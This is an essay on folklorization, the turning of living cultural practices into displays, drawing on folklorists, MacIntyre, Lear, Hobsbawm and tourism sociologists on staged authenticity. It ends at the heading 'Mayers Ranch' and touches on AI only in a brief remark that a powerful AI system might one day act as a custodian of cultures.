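# Folklorization: how cultures are preserved as display while the living practice is lost, and what this suggests about AI

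## What folklorization means and where the idea came from

Folklorization turns a practice that people live by, such as a dance, a rite or a way of telling stories, into a display for others. Anthropologists, folklorists and scholars of music use the term mostly as a criticism. They apply it to tourist shows, state folk ensembles, school pageants and heritage festivals, and they usually imply that a community lost something when its practice moved onto the stage. Scholars have long disputed what the community lost and whether it ever had that thing in the form the critics imagine.

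One clear example of folklorization is a school graduation that the anthropologist Jane Hill attended in 1982 in San Miguel Canoa, in Puebla, Mexico. *Rethinking Folklorization in Ecuador* (McDowell, 2010) quotes her account. A twelve-year-old "Aztec prince" in a loincloth mimed the sacrifice of a fifth-grade "Virgin" in a white robe, who lay on a pine table lent by somebody's parents.

Whatever the Aztecs meant by sacrifice, they did it for an end beyond the performance, while the children did it to be seen. That made the children's pageant a display, which is a performance or exhibit meant to show a practice to an audience. A living practice is an activity that people carry on for its own purposes, by their own standards, with the power to change it or drop it. The pageant didn't take one away, because nobody in San Miguel Canoa had been sacrificing anyone. The dances at such school festivals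 are the more usual case, and Hill thought those "denatured" too. Displays tend to take place within someone's living practice. This one was part of the school's, since the graduation was real and children finished school that day.

### The definition, and two that contradict it

McDowell defines folklorizing, in the sense now most common, as taking a community's expressive culture (songs, tales, dances, costume and ceremonial speech) away from its "original point of production" and presenting it to distant consumers. The distance can be geographical, as when a troupe performs abroad, or social, as when officials from the capital judge village musicians in a theatre.

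Folklorization takes several steps, and different people may carry out each one. *Final Reflections* (Bendix 2005) lists ways people have turned folk culture into something they can handle, which include collecting, classifying, exhibiting, staging, recording and selling it. Selection comes first. Folk song was the first practice that collectors separated from everyday life. Ever since, in Bendix's account, people with political or economic aims have picked aesthetically elaborate practices, because these please the senses and so make people less likely to object when a part stands for the whole. A village's dances therefore reach the stage long before its rules for sharing water do. By the end of the process, Bendix writes, "dance turns into a performance of dance".

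The word has also meant nearly the reverse. Américo Paredes, who according to McDowell was the first to use it in English, used it in 1973 for the way a community absorbs outside material into its tradition and reshapes it to fit the tradition's dominant patterns. His example was a corrido, a Mexican narrative ballad, about a train robbery, which singers had changed to fit the theme of conflict between ethnic groups. David Guss, writing in 2000 about festivals in Venezuela, described the familiar process of adding new costumes and choreography and cleaning up a practice for the stage, but he called it "de-folklorizing". This makes sense if "folklore" means something humble and marginal, since a practice adapted for the concert hall no longer fits that description. In much of Latin America and in Germany, however, "folklore" already suggests something prettified, so the same changes turn a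 practice into folklore. McDowell writes of material being "de-folklorized" when one of his hosts in Ecuador stopped reading folk beliefs out of a book and told a ghost story of his own.

### Moser's secondhand culture

The idea is older than the English word and is usually traced to a 1962 essay by the German folklorist Hans Moser, who wrote of *Folklorismus*, or folklorism. Poljak Istenič (2011) points out in *Texts and Contexts of Folklorism* that the term was already in use by the 1930s, with unrelated meanings. In Russia, for instance, it could refer to novelists' use of oral literature. Moser gave the term its lasting meaning of folk culture passed on and presented at second hand, though he added that he could not yet define it more exactly.

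He was describing a growing public appetite for folk culture at a time when many of its forms were dying out. People wanted these forms but were seldom willing to take them up again as they had been, so they adapted them to their own interests. Józef Burszta, a later Polish researcher, described how folklorism takes only the elements with artistic or emotional appeal, removes them from their setting, often separates them from the people who carried them on, and presents them only in particular places.

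Moser's field, *Volkskunde* (the German study of folk life), had particular reason to worry about secondhand material. According to *‚Volkskultur‘ zwischen Wissenschaft und Gesellschaft* (Wietschorke and Schmidt-Lauber, 2016), nationalist educators from the Weimar Republic to the Nazi years had discredited much of the vocabulary built on the word *Volk*. After the war, Moser set out a programme of exact historical writing about folk culture. Customs that enthusiasts had revived or improved presumably contaminated the record for anyone trying to establish what people in a given village had done, and when.

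Moser called one source of the contamination *Rücklauf*, or "backflow", meaning the return of scholars' interpretations to the people they studied. Hafstein (2018), in *Intangible Heritage as a Festival; or, Folklorization Revisited*, describes how a folklorist publishes a theory about a festival's origin or symbolism, and local people come across it and make it part of the festival. A generation later, another fieldworker asks what the festival means and is told the earlier folklorist's theory. Suppose a villager explains a spring bonfire as an ancient fertility rite. She may be repeating what her great-grandmother believed or what a pamphlet said in 1910, and the visitor can't tell which from her sincerity. Moser concluded that folklorists had to stay vigilant and separate real folk culture from folklorism.

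The worry spread quickly among European scholars. In 1969 Polish, Hungarian, Yugoslav, Swiss and Portuguese ethnologists published replies to a German questionnaire on the subject. Poljak Istenič reports that they agreed folklorism was secondary but disagreed about how to judge it. Researchers in the West mostly discussed it as commerce, while those in the East encountered it in cultural programmes that the authorities sponsored.

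### From Peru to UNESCO

The English word "folklorization" was rarely used until 1991, when the ethnomusicologist Thomas Turino applied it to the Peruvian state's contests, theatre presentations and "folklore" schools for Andean musicians. Turino granted that the administrators meant well and that their work raised the standing of Andean music, but he objected that this happened on the terms of the criollos, the urban elite, and under their control. From the late 1990s, a group of mostly younger anthropologists and ethnomusicologists, working largely in Latin America, adopted the word.

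McDowell finds a theme throughout this literature that he calls privation, the idea that folklorized practices stagnate, fossilize and finally decay. He thinks the theme has a basis in real dilemmas, but that scholars use the word as if it implied this decline, and he offers his own fieldwork in Ecuador as evidence against that assumption.

At UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organization, "folklorization" came to refer to a danger. UNESCO keeps lists of "intangible cultural heritage", its category for practices, skills and expressions that communities recognize as their own heritage. Hafstein writes that in discussions of those lists, "folklorization" is shorthand for how too much outside interest turns a practice into an object, then into a commodity, and changes the community's own relation to it. In a brochure on Mexico's Day of the Dead, UNESCO acknowledged that the festival, which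 millions of people celebrate, faced no major threat, but warned that it could easily lose its significance for those who practise it.

Hafstein proposes a second sense of folklorization, in which folklorists' knowledge and ways of thinking spread through the public until people look at their own lives as a folklorist would. This is *Rücklauf* on the scale of a whole society, but Hafstein does not regard it as contamination. He thinks the discipline had always wanted to change how people see and carry on their own culture.

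His example is the Belgian fry hut, the *fritkot*. In 2014 the National Union of Fryers campaigned to have the huts recognized as heritage and collected more than 50,000 signatures. The union wrote its dossier in an academic style, describing the hut as a small model of society where bankers and bus drivers meet, praising the diversity of flavours, and citing customers' loyalty to their "fry-hut tribe". By 2016 fry-hut culture was on the heritage inventories of all three of Belgium's language communities. The union's president told journalists that the huts had been too ordinary for anyone to notice, that Belgians had learned to value them by seeing foreign visitors' interest, and that Belgians now had to make sure the huts survived.

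The fries show that the second sense of folklorization can occur without the first. Belgians came to see the huts as heritage without anyone having to move them to a distant stage, and a hungry person leaving a football match can still get fries there. Museums, a festival and a Week of the Fry followed, so the second kind of folklorization may well lead to the first. Hafstein suggests that the new way of looking may even affect the flavour, but he offers no evidence for this and does not seem to rely on it.

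### Bausinger's objection

The most serious challenge to the idea came early, from within German folklore studies. In *Zur Kritik der Folklorismuskritik* ("Toward a Critique of Folklorism Criticism", 1966), Hermann Bausinger criticized the people who complained of folklorism.

He first pointed out that firsthand and secondhand traditions are intertwined, so a scholar who separates them for analysis misdescribes what people do. Moser's own concept of *Rücklauf* supports this objection. If published interpretations have been returning to villages for generations, there may be no unaffected tradition left to protect, and in many places no way to find out.

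Critics claimed to recognize folklorism by its make-believe, its artificial patina, its labelling of things as traditional when they did not merit it, and its pretence of being whole and original. Bausinger replied that any representation of traditional culture has these traits, including scholarly ones. He also called folklorism yesterday's applied ethnology, because promoters of folk festivals had taken much of their picture of the old village from earlier folklorists, whose successors were now complaining about the result.

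A taste for the popular had once been a privilege, and on Bausinger's reading, critics of folklorism were really objecting to the democratization of that taste. Hafstein traces its spread from liberal French aristocrats of the late eighteenth century to the clerks, craftsmen and small shopkeepers who, according to French surveys of the 1960s, were fond of folk dancing.

He concluded that folklorism and the criticism of folklorism are, in the long run, identical, because both assume that a complete original existed. The organizer of a costume parade tells the audience that they are seeing the genuine old tradition in full. The critic answers that the genuine tradition existed elsewhere or earlier.

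This objection does defeat much of the criticism. For example, according to UNESCO, the carnival of Barranquilla, in Colombia, grew up in a busy trading city that had no traditions of its own and adopted those that immigrants brought. UNESCO also names growing commercialization as a possible threat to the carnival's traditional expressions, but it is hard to identify an uncommercial original that could be threatened. McDowell's definition keeps a trace of the same assumption in the phrase "original point of production", where, given Bausinger's argument, "original" can safely mean only "earlier".

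"Identical" is too strong, however, because the critic can give up the premise shared with the organizer and still have something to say. The Croatian ethnologist Dunja Rihtman-Auguštin, whose view Poljak Istenič summarizes, saw that the German theory really contrasted two situations, rather than folklore and folklorism as two kinds of thing. The situations are people using a practice in the surroundings where it arose, and people using it elsewhere, where it changes fundamentally. She recommended studying how the two exist side by side and affect each other, which doesn't require a pure original. For example, a parish priest might have invented a dance in 1950 from a songbook and a half-remembered film. If the village has since made it part of every wedding, a ministry can still cut it to six minutes, choose the dancers and leave the weddings without it.

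Turino's complaint about Peru still holds for the same reason. He only needed to show that musicians used to answer to their own communities and now answered to a jury with other tastes, which could be true even if Andean music had never been untouched. Bausinger's social point doesn't answer this complaint either. More kinds of people may enjoy folk dancing than before without the dancers having any more say over it.

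After this objection, a critic can still claim that a practice has been folklorized, but the claim is narrower and harder to prove. The critic has to say who used the practice, what they used it for, who decided how it was done, and which of these changed, without citing the practice's age or purity as evidence.

Folklorists, including theorists, kept using the term "folklorism" even as they criticized it. In *Da capo* (1988), Bausinger looked back on twenty-five years of folklorism and quoted a colleague's hope that folklorists would soon no longer need the term. He doubted that inertia was the only reason they still used it.

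The narrower charge, the one that might concern writers on AI, is that a custodian can preserve everything about a practice that an outsider would recognize and still lose what people did it for. A custodian here means whoever controls the conditions under which a culture continues. Museums and ministries have held that position over particular peoples and customs, and a sufficiently powerful AI system might one day hold it over many more.

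## What a living practice has that a display of it lacks

"What people did it for" is a loose phrase because people take part in the same practice for different reasons. At a village wedding, the couple dance because they have just married, the cousins dance to attract somebody, and the fiddler plays for his fee. If a ministry later puts the dance on a stage, the fiddler still gets his fee and the cousins have more people to attract. A critic who thinks the dance has lost something has to separate the purposes that belong to it from those that only accompanied it. Two philosophers who were not writing about folklorization provide most of what is needed to draw that distinction.

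### MacIntyre on practices

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) thought that to explain what virtues are, he first needed an account of the activities in which people show them, which he called practices. A practice in his sense is a complex, cooperative activity that a society has established, with its own standards of excellence. In trying to meet those standards, people achieve goods that belong to the activity, and over time they extend both their abilities and their ideas of what the activity is for. Chess, football and farming are practices, but tic-tac-toe, throwing a football well and planting turnips are not.

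MacIntyre's main example is a bright seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants candy. MacIntyre offers the child fifty cents' worth of candy for a weekly game and as much again for each win, and he plays so that winning is hard but possible. The child therefore plays to win, but as long as candy is the only reason for playing, the child has every reason to cheat whenever cheating would work. In time, MacIntyre hopes, the child will start to care about things found in chess itself, such as its particular kind of analytical skill and competitive intensity. After that, cheating would only deprive the child of what he or she now wants from the game.

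Candy is a good external to chess, as are the prestige, status and money that adults get from playing. People can always get external goods in some other way, and usually the more one person has, the less there is for everyone else. The goods internal to chess come only from playing it or a very similar game. People cannot describe these goods without talking about such games, and MacIntyre holds that people who have never taken part are not competent to judge them. When one player achieves such a good, the others gain too. In MacIntyre's example, W. G. Grace's new way of batting enriched everyone involved in cricket.

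A dancer in a touring folk ensemble may earn wages, applause and trips abroad, but a good juggler could earn those too. If she gets nothing else from dancing, she is like MacIntyre's child who plays chess for candy. But stage dancing can take years to learn, and she may love it for what it is. Stage dancing can therefore have internal goods, as village dancing can, and a critic can use MacIntyre's distinction to ask whether the dancers now achieve the goods of the wedding dance or those of the theatre.

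MacIntyre also denies that a practice has a fixed goal. People did not judge a medieval painting of a saint by whether the face resembled the saint. Some Flemish and German painters of the fifteenth century made resemblance the goal, and Rembrandt, on MacIntyre's reading, turned the lifelike portrait into a new kind of icon. If a custodian had protected portrait painting in 1350 by forbidding any change to it, painters would have gone on painting saints in the medieval way, and Rembrandt could not have painted as he did.

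Chess needs clubs and medicine needs hospitals, and MacIntyre thinks no practice lasts long without an institution. Institutions have to concern themselves with money, power and status, and he thinks their acquisitiveness always threatens the practice. Because living practices need institutions too, a committee, a budget and a ticket office are weak evidence that a practice has become a display.

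MacIntyre's account fits some folk culture badly because he built it around excellence. Most people at a funeral want to see somebody buried properly rather than to excel at a practice.

### Lear on the Crow

The Crow, a people of the western United States, lived by hunting and fought neighbouring tribes until they gave up that life under pressure and entered a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century. In the late 1920s their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman. He insisted on telling only stories from before the reservation, according to the Museum of Dreams' *The Chickadee Dream*. He said that his people lost heart once the buffalo had gone and never got it back, and added, "After this nothing happened." Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is a philosophical study of what that could mean.

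Lear considers, but sets aside, the reading that Plenty Coups may simply have been describing dejection. Charles Taylor, reviewing the book for *The New York Review of Books*, explains the alternative through Crow warfare. A warrior could plant a stick in the ground and commit to defending the line it marked. He could also count coup, for example by striking an enemy with such a stick. Lear interprets counting coup as the smallest act that forced the other side to recognize a Crow boundary.

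A Crow warrior who planted his coup stick in battle might fail to hold the line. On the reservation, where hunting and war were no longer possible, a Crow man could not even attempt this, so he could not fail at it. Nothing he did could be counting coup, because the fighting that gave the act its meaning had ended. This was true even if he made every one of the old movements at a fair, where visitors might see just what an enemy had once seen.

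*Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, a philosophical commentary, stresses how unusual this kind of loss is. Other peoples have suffered great devastation and rebuilt without finding that their central acts had stopped making sense. Lear, borrowing Heidegger's word, calls the Crow's loss ontological, meaning that it concerned what a person could do or be at all. The commentary also describes him as uncertain about how total the loss was, and the doubt seems reasonable, since many Crow survived and Plenty Coups went on leading them. However, the point about counting coup requires only that the setting for that act had gone, not any claim about Crow culture as a whole, and it allows that the act could return if the setting did.

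### Five questions

Together, the two accounts suggest five questions to ask about an activity that may have become a display. Neither philosopher worded them this way or proposed them as a test.

1. Does the activity do what participants do it for?
2. Can it go well or badly by their standards?
3. Do people learn it by taking part?
4. Can practitioners change it, refuse it or end it?
5. Does anything outside the performance depend on it?

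The question about purpose comes from the Crow. In that question, "participants" has to mean the people whose practice is supposed to have been lost. If the word included the cast of a show, every display would pass, because the cast intends to put on a show and does so.

The question about standards draws on both philosophers, since a Crow warrior could fail at planting a stick and a chess player can win while playing badly. A festival jury also applies standards, but a dancer who tries to meet only those is no longer accountable to the people she used to dance with.

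MacIntyre claims that people come to recognize internal goods through experience, so learning matters. Someone who copies a dance from a film may get every step right and never find out why anyone cared about it. In *Indigenous Dances on Stage*, Brenda Farnell raises a similar worry about what she calls embodied knowledge when people adapt Indigenous dances for the theatre. She also examines authenticity, authority and authorship as related concepts.

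Practitioners have authority over a practice when they can change it, whether or not they do. A congregation that has repeated the same liturgy for four hundred years may still hold full authority over it, provided its members could have changed it. Turino's Andean musicians could have kept every tune they knew and still lost this authority to the contest juries.

The question about dependence concerns only consequences that belong to the practice itself. A wedding gives people in-laws and heirs. A hotel may depend on the visitors a staged wedding attracts, but a golf course could attract them too. The hotel's income is what MacIntyre calls an external good, and if it counted, almost any successful show would qualify as a living practice.

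### A wedding, a Mass and a new festival

Suppose an open-air museum stages a farm wedding every afternoon, with full vows and accurate costumes. The re-enactment is a display in every respect that concerns marriage. It doesn't do what weddings are for, because nobody is married at the end, and no household or inheritance depends on it. It can go badly because the actor playing the groom forgets his lines, but not because he already has a wife, as a real wedding can. The actors learned their parts by rehearsing, as they would for any play, and a director decides what they do.

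A staged wedding at the museum doesn't mean that anyone has lost anything. The actors may have husbands and wives of their own, and couples in the nearby town still marry. A display replaces a living practice only when nothing else still does what the practice did, as happened with the Crow. On the other hand, if a couple legally married on the museum's stage, with the same script and costumes, their wedding would be real, and visitors might not notice any difference.

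A choir of unbelievers who sing a Mass in a concert hall is harder to classify. The concert isn't worship, since no priest consecrates anything and a Catholic in the audience would not count it as attending Mass. But it easily qualifies as music, which MacIntyre includes among his practices. The singers learned by singing, can recognize a bad entry and can drop the piece next season. They also share many standards with a church choir, such as singing in tune. The sensible conclusion is that they are carrying on a living practice of choral singing with material from a practice of worship that they are not carrying on.

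The singers' unbelief matters less here than one might expect. If the same choir sang the same notes at a Sunday service, the congregation would have its Mass, whatever the singers believed. The activity as a whole has a purpose, which some of the people who help with it may not share.

Finally, suppose residents of a town started a lantern procession ten years ago, after a flood, and have come to care about it. They do it to remember the flood and to see their neighbours, and it serves both purposes. They complained the year the route was too long. Children learn to make lanterns at a kitchen table with someone who made them last year, the residents have already moved the date once, and the money they collect along the way goes to households that flood again. The procession counts as a living practice on all five questions. If the regional tourist board then took it over and fixed the date,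 the route and the design of the lanterns, a photograph might look exactly the same, but the residents would have lost their authority over it. In time the answers to the other four questions might change too.

### Age and unchanged form

None of the five questions is about how old an activity is or how closely it matches an earlier version. A living practice can be new, as the lantern procession shows. Ben Finney's *The Sin at Awarua* (1999) describes a real ceremony whose planners hoped to create a new alliance of Polynesian voyaging peoples. The ceremony did not exactly follow ancient protocol, but Finney judges that it succeeded in dramatizing the revival of Polynesian voyaging and how this was bringing long-separated peoples together.

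Age does not make a practice a living one either. A village may dance the same steps at its weddings for three centuries. If the last young couples then move away, the weddings stop, but those who remain can go on performing the dance every August for visitors.

A change in form can be a sign that a practice is alive. In his introduction to *The Invention of Tradition* (Hobsbawm and Ranger, 1983), the historian Eric Hobsbawm distinguishes custom, which has to adapt because life does, from tradition, which is meant to stay the same. In a court of law, he writes, custom is what the judges do and tradition is the wig and robe. A museum could keep the wig for ever but not the judging, because judges have to decide cases that nobody has brought before.

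Hobsbawm also observes that things become freer for symbolic use once they have no practical one. Cavalry officers' spurs mattered more to the dress uniform when there were no horses. The spurs kept their shape, but nobody could have learned anything about riding from how officers now wore them. They still served to mark a man as a cavalry officer.

### The constructivist objection

Many anthropologists would regard this search for a loss as misconceived. On the constructivist view, people make their traditions in the present rather than receiving them from the past. Bausinger had already attacked the idea of a complete original, and the English-language debate of the 1980s led to a more general argument:

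1. Many traditions that look ancient are recent, and some had inventors.
2. Even old traditions exist only as people interpret them in the present, and each new interpretation changes them.
3. No tradition therefore has a core that stays the same throughout its history.
4. People can lose a tradition only if it has such a core.
5. People therefore lose nothing when a tradition moves onto a stage.

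Hobsbawm supplies much of the evidence for the premise about recent origins. The British monarchy's pageantry in its modern form dates from the late nineteenth century, and the royal Christmas broadcast from 1932. He defines an invented tradition as a set of ritual or symbolic practices that instil values through repetition and imply continuity with a past, and he calls this continuity "largely factitious". He says that even an old carol such as "God rest ye merry, Gentlemen" is new in one sense. People in England stopped creating folk carols in the seventeenth century, and middle-class collectors later revived the old ones for churches and women's institutes, from which they spread to street singers.

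He did not conclude that there is nothing to lose. He warned against confusing the strength and adaptability of "genuine traditions" with invention. He thought old practices had bound people to specific duties, while invented ones mostly promoted vague ideas such as loyalty and playing the game. This contrast depends on some traditions not being invented, which contradicts the other half of the argument.

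The case against loss comes from Richard Handler and Jocelyn Linnekin, anthropologists who compared Quebec and Hawaii in "Tradition, Genuine or Spurious" (1984). Handler makes it most directly in *Creating Tradition* (1984), a review of a book by the sociologist Edward Shils. Shils accepted that traditions change constantly and that nothing survives intact, but he also wrote of their "essential elements", which an outside observer could recognize from one generation to the next, and of ideas that are lost when nobody takes them up. Handler asks why anyone should speak of essential elements if everything keeps changing. He argues that calling something lost suggests it once had an identity apart from any interpretation, and that one might as well say people lose a tradition every time they reinterpret it.

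The argument succeeds against Shils. If the substance of a tradition is a set of elements passed on unchanged, few traditions have ever had any substance, and a critic who complains that folklorization has destroyed that substance is mourning something imaginary. The argument's first three steps are more or less sound.

The fourth premise, that people can lose a tradition only if it has an unchanging core, is false. People can also lose what a practice currently does for them and their power to decide about it. Even if counting coup had a recent origin and Crow warriors reinterpreted it in every generation, a man could count coup before the reservation and could not afterwards. Calling a reinterpretation a loss also makes more sense in some cases than in others. A village that gives its wedding dance a new meaning and goes on dancing it at weddings keeps its use of the dance and its authority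 over it. If a ministry takes over the dance, the villagers may lose the power to change its meaning again.

Handler's own work on Quebec describes such changes. *In Search of the Folk Society* (1983) argues that folklorists there "objectified" traditional culture by putting it in new settings and giving it new meanings, and so changed what they had meant to preserve. We can compare a song in the two settings, as Rihtman-Auguštin recommended, without assuming that the song is timeless.

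Purposes and authority are also matters of interpretation, as a constructivist could point out, but that does not make them arbitrary. Marriage exists only because people treat certain acts as making a marriage, yet whether two people are married is still a fact. The Crow could not restore counting coup by deciding among themselves to see things differently, because it depended on recognition from the enemy.

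Johnson (2008) reports that Linnekin left the anthropology department of the University of Hawai'i in the wake of its quarrels over the invention of tradition, during which some native scholars had made accusations against her. The subject was understandably painful, since an opponent of a Hawaiian claim could take "invented" to mean that there was nothing to respect. If what matters is a ceremony's function and authority, proof that it is recent does not help that opponent much.

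### Where the test stays vague

The constructivists' doubts about boundaries are harder to answer. Handler points out that a group's boundaries depend on what the people involved, including anthropologists, take for granted, and four of the five questions refer to "participants" or "practitioners" or things they do together. Most Catholics, for example, cannot change the Mass. If only the people in the pews count as practitioners, the Church's central rite fails the question about authority. If bishops count too, the rite passes, but then a ministry of culture may claim to be part of the dance tradition it funds. It seems right to ask whether those in charge take part themselves and live with the results, though this is also a matter of degree.

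The purpose of a practice can also change. Hobsbawm quotes a study of prosperous Danish farmers who revived their old regional dress and folk dances around 1900. They were setting themselves apart from townspeople and from the labourers and cottagers below them, though the revival looked like nostalgia. Clothes that people in the region had once ordinarily worn became a way of asserting class. We can use the five questions to identify both the loss and the gain, but not to weigh one against the other. There is also no passing score. An activity with three good answers out of five may be a practice in decline, a display that is becoming a living practice, or something that has always been a bit of both.

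It is also unclear who should judge whether a practice has lost its internal goods. If MacIntyre is right that inexperienced people are incompetent judges of these goods, a visiting critic can't tell that they are gone by watching a performance. Dancers who make their living performing for tourists have the experience, but they may also have reasons to say that nothing has changed. MacIntyre leaves some room for outsiders, since he accepts the judgment of a person willing to learn systematically what a painter has to teach. A good ethnographer comes close to fitting that description, but even she would have to rely on older dancers' memories to compare the practice with how it used to be.

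The answers also don't settle whether a loss is bad. Lear notes that the final thing a Crow warrior wanted from his enemy was his scalp. The end of intertribal war ended counting coup, but it also prevented many violent deaths. Someone can think the end of counting coup was a real loss to the Crow without wanting the war back. Whether anyone has a duty to a culture to preserve it is a separate question.

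## Staged authenticity: what visitors are shown

A visitor can watch a whole village dance without learning whether the dancers could refuse to perform it, or whether they also dance it at weddings when no visitors are there. To find out, she may go to a rehearsal or accept an invitation to a dancer's house. Sociologists of tourism have studied what happens when hosts expect visitors to do this.

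### Front and back regions

The idea of staged authenticity builds on a distinction that the sociologist Erving Goffman drew in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959). In the front region, such as a parlour or a reception office, people perform for an audience. In the back region, such as a kitchen or a boiler room, they prepare, relax and hide whatever might spoil the performance. Performers can enter both regions, the audience can enter only the front, and outsiders can enter neither. Goffman used "performance" broadly enough to cover a waiter being polite to a diner he dislikes.

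The distinction between front and back regions is different from the distinction between display and living practice. A priest says Mass in a front region, yet the Mass is a living practice. A visitor who got into the dressing room behind a museum's staged farm wedding would be in a back region but would find only actors.

People nevertheless tend to look for the truth in back regions. Dean MacCannell's *Staged Authenticity* (1973) attributes this to the value modern people place on intimacy. Being "one of them" partly means sharing their back regions, and even a back region without secrets makes people believe there is more than they can see. Tourists want to see life as local people live it, so they try to get behind the front. MacCannell quotes a travel writer who recommended a small Spanish town because it was a living village and not a restoration of one.

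MacCannell argued against the historian Daniel Boorstin, who had written in 1961 that tourists prefer contrived "pseudo-events". None of the accounts MacCannell had collected supported this. He thought tourists wanted authenticity as much as Boorstin did, and that tourists themselves often despised other tourists. However, his accounts were mostly newspaper travel articles and stories from people he knew. People who write travel articles presumably care more about authenticity than people who go abroad to lie on a beach. MacCannell probably overstated how many tourists are searching for authenticity, but enough are for hosts to build things for them.

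### Six stages from front to back

MacCannell uses the term "staged authenticity" for settings arranged so that visitors believe they are seeing real local life. In *Back to Front*, an interview about Goffman's influence, he and Apchain discuss how the idea began. MacCannell had watched a chef, probably in a film, prepare an elaborate salad in front of the diners. Food was supposed to be prepared in a back region, out of diners' sight, but the restaurant had made it part of the show. He first called this "inauthentic demystification", then settled on "staged authenticity".

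His 1973 paper divides the distance between front and back into six stages:

1. A front region in Goffman's sense, such as a parlour, which tourists want to get past.
2. A front region with decorations that suggest a back region. A seafood restaurant hangs a fishing net on the wall, and no diner takes the room for a boathouse.
3. A front region that hosts have organized entirely to look like a back region. MacCannell's examples include simulated moon walks for television audiences.
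4. A back region that is open to outsiders, as when officials reveal the details of secret diplomatic negotiations.
5. A back region that people clean up or alter a little because they sometimes let outsiders look in. Some orchestras sell tickets to rehearsals, where the players still rehearse but may be more careful about what they say.
6. A back region in Goffman's sense, such as a kitchen that diners never see, which is what tourists hope to reach.

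MacCannell admitted that the stages would be hard to tell apart in practice, especially a good simulation of a back region and a real one opened to visitors. The difference matters because people would do the work in the real one even if no visitors came. He contrasted the New York Stock Exchange, where sightseers watch from a balcony as traders do their ordinary work, with Disneyland, where the exhibitions exist only for visitors.

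A tourist setting can contain something entirely real. In 1970, when an emergency on the Apollo 13 moon mission put the astronauts in danger, tourists at the Manned Spacecraft Center watched reporters at work through plate-glass windows and listened to the voice of Mission Control. One man said it was like being part of it, though he was only a spectator.

### Why looking harder does not settle it

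A visitor who doubts a show can usually check it by going backstage. But her hosts may have staged the back region too, along with whatever lies behind it. MacCannell wrote that some places seem to offer "an infinite regression of stage sets". He also considered a false back more dangerous than a false front, and called it a "superlie". A visitor who has seen a false back believes she has resolved the doubts she might have kept after seeing only a front.

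An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose a visitor sees soot on the walls, an unmade bed and a grandmother shelling beans, and concludes that a family lives in the house. If nine in ten real homes in the district look like this, and so do nine in ten houses that hosts have furnished for tours, she should be as unsure as she was before she went in. More details of the same kind won't help her, because a competent host would have supplied those too.

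MacCannell's own examples are open to this doubt. A cloth merchant in Damascus invited a woman he knew to see his silk factory, then opened a door behind the counter. In a small dark room, two men in their underwear were passing a shuttle back and forth on a hand loom. The merchant told her that a bolt of silk like that took a year to weave, and closed the door. MacCannell treats this as a real glimpse of a back region. It may have been one, but the merchant had silk to sell, and saying that it took a year to weave could help him justify a higher price.

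Kara Kelliher (2018) recalls in *We are the Big Six* that she visited a Maasai village near the Masai Mara game reserve in Kenya as a student, before she returned as an anthropologist. Her group saw a stick and a rock in the middle of the enclosure and heard that they marked the place where the village circumcised its boys. She could not have found out whether this was true by examining the stick and the rock. It would have helped to ask a boy's family, rather than a guide, whether he had been circumcised there.

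Better evidence comes from things that hosts would find hard to stage, or would not bother to stage because they expect no visitors. A ceremony is probably not only for tourists if it goes ahead after the tour bus cancels, if its date follows the harvest when the hotels would prefer August, or if local people quarrel about how to do it. Researchers can also find out who pays whom, who can call the event off, and where the performers sleep. *Life Story as a Tourism Commodity among the Kenyan "Maasai"* describes "cultural villages" that range from lived-in homes to sites that performers leave after the show. In one community, all of these villages look like ordinary homesteads, so a daytime visitor might not be able to tell which kind she was in unless she stayed into the night.

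Long stays help partly because keeping up a show for a year is exhausting. MacCannell thought that bus tours of Haight-Ashbury, the hippie district of San Francisco, could not replace studies by researchers who had taken part in life there. Those researchers were outsiders too, and residents may have had reasons to impress them.

Someone who knows how an event came about can establish more quickly whether it was staged, though the organizers may object. In *Culture on Tour*, the anthropologist Bruner describes telling a tour group he was leading that their hosts had set up a dance for tourists. He eventually lost the job. Bruner wanted tourists to become "reflexive", which according to the University of Illinois News Bureau meant continually questioning both the presentation of a culture and their own assumptions about it.

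Visitors can also be too suspicious. The sociologist Erik Cohen pointed out in 1979 that tourists can mistake a real event for a staged one. A visitor who has learned that behind-the-scenes areas are sometimes staged may think a real funeral is a performance and feel pleased that she wasn't fooled.

### Cohen and Wang on authenticity

Some tourists don't mind a staged setting. MacCannell quotes a woman in Tangier who noticed that a persistent rug seller was wearing well-tailored slacks and a baby-blue cashmere sweater under his robes. She had expected something of the kind and found it funny, so it is hard to call her the victim of a superlie.

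In "Authenticity and Commoditization in Tourism" (1988), Cohen argued that authenticity is negotiable, because people apply stricter or looser standards depending on what they want. A curator may reject a carving because its maker meant to sell it, while a holidaymaker is satisfied if it is handmade and in a local style. Tourists who travel for recreation may treat a performance as a game of make-believe with the performers and judge it as a show.

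Cohen also argued that authenticity can emerge over time. People may at first regard something as contrived, but later even experts may accept it as a genuine part of a culture. Inuit soapstone carving, for example, developed largely for sale to outsiders, and buyers and museums now regard it as Inuit art. Cohen thought that even Disneyland might one day count as an authentic American tradition.

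Cohen's account is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a practice first staged for visitors can never become authentic. But it describes when other people come to recognize a practice as authentic, which may not be when its practitioners begin to set their own standards. Guidebooks may come to call a hotel's fire dance authentic while the hotel still decides every step. Carvers may develop demanding standards of their own long before any curator accepts their work.

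Ning Wang, in "Rethinking Authenticity in Tourism Experience" (1999), distinguished three kinds of authenticity. Objective authenticity belongs to originals, such as a mask whose labelled age an expert has confirmed. Constructive authenticity is what tourists and those who cater to them project onto things through their expectations and beliefs, so that a village seems authentic because it matches a traveller's idea of one. Existential authenticity is a state in which tourists feel more fully themselves than in everyday life. Wang thought they could achieve this by hiking, dancing or being with their families, whether or not the things around them were original.

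Existential authenticity helps explain why people enjoy trips on which everything is obviously staged, but it reveals very little about the hosts. A visitor who joins a dance and feels free for the first time in years has learned something about herself, but she would feel the same if the hosts had not danced it at a wedding since 1950. Performers' feelings about a dance could also be separate from whether it survives outside the show, since they may care about it more or less after years of staging it.

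Whether visitors misunderstand what they see is therefore a separate question from whether a community has lost a practice. An audience can know that a dance is a show for tourists when nobody dances it anywhere else. Visitors can also mistake a show for village life while actual village life continues a mile away.

### Mayers Ranch

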